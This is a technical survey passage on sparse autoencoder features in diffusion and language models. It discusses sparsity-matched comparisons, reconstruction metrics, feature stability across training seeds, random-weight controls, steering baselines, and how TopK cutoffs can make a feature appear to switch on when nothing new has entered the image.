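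*DSTAR* (2026) found that in PixArt-Sigma, activations at neighbouring denoising steps become more alike as the number of steps in a run increases from 10 to 50. Recording every step therefore adds increasingly redundant data. To choose how often to record, Yeung and colleagues replaced each activation with the last one they would have kept, rescaled to fit. The average relative squared error was 0.048 when they kept every fifth step, 0.142 for every tenth and 0.414 for every 25th. They chose every tenth as a compromise between accuracy and dataset size.

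Activations at neighbouring positions also resemble each other, so TIDE trains on a random sample of tokens. Some of this similarity may only reflect the large entries. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although only their first entries match. Gan and colleagues found that the large entries exaggerate the similarity between activations at different positions in this way. Researchers should therefore measure this similarity after centring or rescaling the activations.

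Near-copies also make the test error too low if researchers split activations at random into training and test sets, because almost every test vector then has a near-copy from the same picture in the training set. Putting all activations from a picture in the same set avoids this.

### Comparing codes at equal sparsity

More active features usually allow a better reconstruction, so a fair comparison has to hold their number constant, but it is hard to decide whether to count them per step or per trajectory. ReSAE uses an average of 50 active features for a whole trajectory of six recorded steps, or about 8.3 per step. An autoencoder that encodes each step separately with k = 50 uses 300 for the same trajectory, which gives a person six times as many features to read even though both settings are described as 50.

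Yeung and colleagues therefore gave their shared dictionary 8 active features per step (48 per trajectory) and their per-step dictionaries 10 (60 per trajectory). The number of active features can change which method appears best. In their steering test, ReSAE increased CLIP similarity by 0.337, compared with 0.255 for per-step dictionaries with 50 active features per step and 0.387 for those with 10. ReSAE's differences from both are within the margin of error.

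The codes aren't equivalent despite their equal counts, because a ReSAE feature has one strength for all six steps, while a feature in the other two designs has a separate strength for each step. The average of 8.3 is also a poor guide to any particular step, because many more of ReSAE's features change most at the first transition than at later ones.

Differences in sparsity can also distort comparisons of dead features. TopK fixes the number of active features, but JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and so controls the number only indirectly. Simon and colleagues aimed for 64 active features on AlphaFold3, but JumpReLU with centring had more than 640 active at a time, though it left no dead features.

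### Storage and computation

Yeung and colleagues generated 50,000 training pictures, each with 64 positions, which gives 3.2 million trajectories. With six steps of 1,280 entries, the sums are:

3,200,000 × 7,680 ≈ 24.6 billion numbers

24.6 billion × 4 bytes ≈ 98 GB

This size is for one layer of one model, stored at 32-bit precision. Storing the activations from all 50 steps would have taken about 440 GB, even at lower precision.

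The linear predictions need a matrix for each of the five transitions and 64 positions:

5 × 64 × 1,280 × 1,280 ≈ 524 million weights

That is about nine times as many parameters as in the autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder have 2 × 7,680 × 3,840 ≈ 59 million. Yet fitting the predictions and subtracting them took less than one hour on an A100 GPU, because ridge regression can be solved directly. Generating the pictures and recording activations took about 11 GPU-hours, and training all the reported autoencoders took about 672.

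The number of weights matters more for accuracy than for time. With 50,000 pictures, each prediction has about 39 examples per input entry. For DiT-XL/2, Yeung and colleagues had only 10,000 pictures and 1,152 entries, or fewer than nine examples per entry. This shortage probably explains why separate predictions for each position generalised worse on that model than shared ones, which could learn from all 256 positions.

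Storage grows in proportion to the number of recorded steps, but a trajectory autoencoder's weights grow with the square of that number if the dictionary keeps the same size relative to the input. Going from six steps to 50 would multiply storage by about 8 and the weights by about 69, to roughly 4 billion. Finer timing therefore adds many more weights to a trajectory dictionary than to one that reads each step separately.

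### Why a low error is not enough

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error while learning little about the picture. The large entry is 1,000 in early steps and 600 in late ones. If half of the activations come from each stage, its variance is 200² = 40,000, while the other 1,279 entries, with a variance of 1 each, add only 1,279. An autoencoder that reproduced only the large entry would explain 97 per cent of the variance, though it had learned only whether the step was early or late.

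The ranking of two autoencoders can also depend on how researchers calculate the error. When Yeung and colleagues rebuilt whole trajectories from the code, the raw-trajectory SAE explained more of the variance than ReSAE. When they supplied the true activation from the previous recorded step and used the code only for the change, ReSAE explained 76 per cent and the raw-trajectory SAE 72 per cent. The second calculation makes both autoencoders look better than they are, because the linear prediction alone explains 67 per cent.

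A low reconstruction error also does not mean that the dictionary is useful. *D-Scope* showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately while using few of its features. It also cites SAEBench, a set of tests for language models in which better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on practical tasks.

Running the model on the reconstructions tests whether they preserve what later layers need. For language models, Brzozowski and Chung report the recovered cross-entropy:

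(H* − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts the next word. H_orig is its value for the unchanged model, H* is its value when the reconstructions replace the layer's activations, and H_0 is its value when those activations are set to zero. If H_orig is 3, H* is 3.5 and H_0 is 8, the score is (3.5 − 8) / (3 − 8) = 0.9, so the reconstructions preserve 90 per cent of the layer's contribution to the prediction.

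One can calculate a similar score for the SDXL Turbo dictionaries by dividing the LPIPS distance when a block's update is reconstructed by the distance when it is removed, then subtracting the result from 1. This gives 1 − 0.219/0.512 = 0.57 for down.2.1 and 1 − 0.110/0.521 = 0.79 for up.0.1. These values are approximate, but up.0.1 scores higher than down.2.1 here and lower on explained variance.

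In a diffusion model, the replacement should continue through the whole run, so that the test also includes errors that build up from step to step. The finished pictures need more than one measure, because any visible change worsens the LPIPS score, even if the new picture is equally good, and FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt.

Substitution still doesn't test whether the features are meaningful, since an exact copy of the activations would get a perfect score.

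## Whether the learned features are the model's own

Researchers make two claims about the directions in a dictionary. The strong claim is that the network computes with them, so later layers respond to each direction as a unit. The weak claim is that the directions are a useful description, which helps people predict and change what the model does. A description can be accurate and useful without matching the mechanism. For example, a photo editor can describe the colours on a screen by hue, saturation and brightness, and moving one of those sliders has a predictable effect, even though the screen produces the colours by mixing red, green and blue light.

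The weak claim requires only that a dictionary does better than simpler tools at some task. Good reconstructions and successful edits support it, but they do not settle the strong claim that the learned features are the model's own. If the strong claim is true, independent training runs should also find the same directions, and a network with random weights should not yield equally good ones.

### Could there be one correct dictionary?

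Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a single correct dictionary can exist under certain conditions, even though several codes reproduced the same activation in the first section's small example. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, and that no combination of up to 2K of these directions cancels out. Two different codes with at most K features each then can't give the same activation, because their difference would be a combination that cancels out. The small example meets the second condition for K = 1, since no two of its four directions are parallel. It fails for K = 2, because four directions can't be linearly independent in two dimensions.

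If the data also contain enough different combinations of features, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least 2K features for some inputs. The theorem doesn't show that real models meet these conditions. Images are a difficult case because their features often occur together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. In a diffusion model, the same problem affects any content that always appears at one particular noise level.

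The theory also predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common features of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Some broad features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew and then returned in still larger dictionaries, as predicted. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This is good evidence for the strong claim, but the study doesn't include image models.

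### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

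By this measure, two dictionaries for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses some of a model's interpretable features. TopK autoencoders were less repeatable than those with an L1 penalty, and most of the diffusion dictionaries use TopK or BatchTopK.

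The two studies can both be right, because a large dictionary can contain a stable core of common features while most of the rest change from run to run. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, which is about 2 per cent of a dictionary of 131,072. Barez and colleagues also describe frequent features with a clear meaning as the most stable, and recommend that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction loss.

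In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that change between training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged reconstruction and text prediction much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

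The unstable features also lay in a similar part of the activation space in every run, though the autoencoders learned different axes within it. This fits the weak claim well, because each set of axes can describe the region, but it gives no reason to treat one set as the model's own.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling the features from several runs, dropping near-duplicates and building a new dictionary from the features that recur most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Brzozowski and Chung found that aligned training, which they also use against dead features, makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar. They attribute the stability of archetypal SAEs, another remedy, to the runs having shared their starting values.

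Dictionaries that start from the same weights could also mislead researchers who compare denoising steps. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their random initial values during training. The cartoon feature of Tinaz and colleagues has the same number across dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries began with the same weights. If so, some of the apparent continuity between steps may come from those shared weights. Training each dictionary with a different seed would remove this explanation.

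Lei and Yao used the same autoencoder throughout, so SharedSAE's overlap of 0.525 between sets of starting noises does not measure repeatability across training runs. The overlap could be 0.525 even if every training run produced exactly the same dictionary, because different pictures of a horse can activate different features. Measuring repeatability across training runs would require keeping the pictures fixed and training SharedSAE again with new initial weights. Lei and Yao's stability tests vary the prompts, the starting noise and the range of denoising steps, but not the training seed.

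### Random networks and random dictionaries

If features come from what a network has learned, they should get worse when its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model described a sample of the features and used each description to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

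The random networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each word received a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that a random network passes on structure already in its input. If the input vector for "horse" is always the same, an autoencoder can find a feature for "horse" even if the network has learned nothing about horses.

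Features did become more abstract in the deeper layers of trained networks, where they responded to a wider variety of words. In random networks, features in deeper layers still responded to only one or a few words. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects learned computation, and the feature's ability to group very different inputs is better evidence.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They either froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or required the decoder directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.72. The cosine limit still allows some learning, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to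 its starting point has 36 per cent of its squared length perpendicular to it. But high scores on these measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. The true features exist by construction here, so an autoencoder can miss features even when they are present. Poor repeatability is therefore stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against the idea that networks have features of their own.

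Controls in diffusion research have not tested whether the features depend on training. The style-removal control in *D-Scope* showed only that the choice of feature matters in a trained network. A closer equivalent to the test by Heap and colleagues would randomise the weights of the denoising network, run it on the same noisy image latents and train a new autoencoder on its activations. The latents would have to come from the trained model or from noised photographs, because a network with random weights can't generate pictures.

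A control using a network with random weights would be particularly useful for claims about when features activate. The share of noise in the input falls during generation, so the random network's activations would change too, and an autoencoder trained on them might well learn features that switch on at certain steps. Only timing that differs from this baseline would be evidence of something the model has learned.

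### Simple methods that steer as well or better

The weak claim depends on whether a dictionary does its job better than a simpler tool. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering two Gemma 2 language models towards them, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. A detection score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

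| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAE features did worse than the difference between average activations, which takes one subtraction to compute. Wu and colleagues partly blame the features' automatically written labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. Using labelled examples to choose features nearly closed the gap in detection but didn't improve steering, so a feature that responds to a concept evidently doesn't always produce it.

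The replies build on this difference. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each feature on how well its associated words match the text that activates it, and separately on how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Features with high effect scores steered much better than those that only matched the input, which steered poorly even when they seemed relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features only by how their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model. It suggests adding features whose directions are similar to that of a classifier for the behaviour, because a dictionary may have split one concept among several features.

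Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from dictionaries with about 131,000 features and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the sites, these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA but remained below prompting. The result shows that some features steer well once a researcher has found them, but 50 selected matches are too few to show that a dictionary has a good feature for any concept a user might want.

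Several diffusion studies include equally simple baselines, with similar results. Whole-block updates did as well as SAE features in RIEBench, and activation differences did better than single features in *D-Scope*. Other studies compare SAEs with neurons or ITDA. Prompting is a weaker baseline for local image edits than for steering text, because a new prompt also changes the rest of the image.

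Tests of concept removal would benefit from more such baselines. For example, Lei and Yao describe CASteer, which adds a steering vector for each concept to the attention outputs, but they leave it out of their comparison of methods for removing nudity. Including it would help show whether removal needs a sparse dictionary.

Losing to a simple baseline weakens the case for SAEs as a tool for control. It is much weaker evidence against the strong claim, because the baseline, a difference between average activations, may combine several features that the model uses separately.

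### What a name can miss

Researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most, so the name may not describe the examples that activate it weakly. If a feature is active in 10,000 images, the 64 that *D-Scope* uses are 0.64 per cent of them.

The name researchers give a feature also depends on which images they compare. SharedSAE's feature 6223 responds to cats, dogs and horses, and its average strength is 10 to 100 times lower on the other concepts Lei and Yao tested, so "four-legged animal" describes it better than "cat". But "cat" would seem a good name to someone who compared only cats, trucks and flowers. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work in which the apparent meaning of a language model's neuron changed with the dataset.

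In a diffusion model, a feature's name may also apply only to some denoising steps. A feature that marks fur in late steps could respond to a rough outline in early ones. A fairer test of the name would sample images from several steps and from the full range of the feature's activation strengths. It would also include images that match the name but don't activate the feature.

### When a feature only seems to switch on

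Even a well-named feature can appear in the autoencoder's code at a denoising step when nothing new has entered the image. The two likely explanations are that a change in activation size moved the feature into the top k and that the training loss favoured features tied to one step.

In this example, an autoencoder has four orthogonal directions and k = 2. One feature represents a component that is the same at every step and in every picture. The other three represent the picture's content, which grows from step to step but keeps the same proportions. The table shows each feature's strength before TopK and marks the two that TopK keeps.

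| Feature | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant component | 1.0 (kept) | 1.0 (kept) | 1.0 |
| Fur | 1.2 (kept) | 1.8 (kept) | 2.4 (kept) |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 (kept) |
| Shadow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The constant component never changed, and grass was present throughout at half the strength of fur. Someone reading only the codes would wrongly conclude that the constant component disappeared at step 3 and that grass first appeared then.

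TopK produces the false onset only because the strengths grew unequally. If all four had doubled, it would have kept the same two features. A fixed threshold, which BatchTopK uses after training, can switch a feature on even when all the strengths grow in proportion. With a threshold of 1.1, grass would still switch on at step 3.

SharedSAE could produce such errors because it scales activations by block but not by step, and Lei and Yao report a strong trend over time in the features' raw strengths. SharedSAE's timestep terms can also push a feature into the top 20. Comparing the blocks' shares of activity has the same problem, because shares calculated from the code leave out every feature below the cutoff.

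The training loss can also affect the timing of features. ReSAE is trained with a loss that favours features that change at one transition, and its lead on this measure shrank when Yeung and colleagues used plain differences between steps. With a separate dictionary for each step, every feature belongs to one step by design.

Each explanation calls for its own control:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would rule it out |
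|---|---|---|
| TopK cutoff | Read the strengths before TopK | The feature still rises suddenly |
| Timestep input | Encode the same activation with several timesteps | The code stays the same |
| Training loss | Shuffle the recorded steps separately for each picture and retrain | Few features are tied to one step |
| New content | Remove the feature's direction before its apparent onset | The picture loses that content |

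Reading the feature strengths before TopK is applied would reveal the error in the example, because grass rises steadily from 0.6 to 1.2. Raising k to 3 would also work, since the constant component, fur and grass would then be active at all three steps. Dividing each activation by its length would not help, because it doesn't change the order of the features. Subtracting each step's average activation would remove the constant component, which is the same in every picture.

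Shuffling the denoising steps removes any typical onset of features from the data. If an autoencoder trained on the shuffled data still learns many features tied to one step, the method has produced them.

To test for new content, one can remove exactly the part of an activation h that lies along the feature's unit-length direction f:

h′ = h − (h · f) f

At step 1 of the example, this edit reduces the strength of the grass feature by 0.6. If the feature were absent at that step, h · f would be zero and the edit would change nothing. Directions in a real dictionary overlap, so the edit can also remove part of another feature. Removing a random direction with an equally large component would therefore be a useful comparison.

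### Useful without being unique

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a feature can be useful even if it is not the only correct unit. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation of a vision model to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and usable for making precise changes to the model's behaviour. None of these requirements depends on the dictionary being unique. On this view, a feature is a hypothesis, and researchers support it by correctly predicting the effect of an intervention.

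Some diffusion features have passed such tests, including the SDXL Turbo features that GPT-4o captioned and the body-part features that Jiang and colleagues set to zero. The predictions could have failed in both cases, so these results are better evidence than a set of matching top images.

Dictionaries can also be about equally useful without containing the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared language-model dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million, a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B came close to the reference in reconstruction and in finding concepts with a single feature, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched features in the reference. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. The autoencoders may have shared their initial weights,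 because in two of the three matched pairs described for a related autoencoder, both features have the same index. If so, independently initialized runs would probably match even less.

Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activation space. That is reasonable for editing pictures, where any division that gives the intended result will do, but less so for deciding when a concept appears, because the answer can depend on the division. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for horses that becomes active at step 5, while another has a feature for legs that starts at step 5 and one for manes that starts at step 12. Either dictionary might work equally well for removing horses, but the horse's onset would differ between them. A claimed onset is more convincing if it recurs in dictionaries trained with different seeds.
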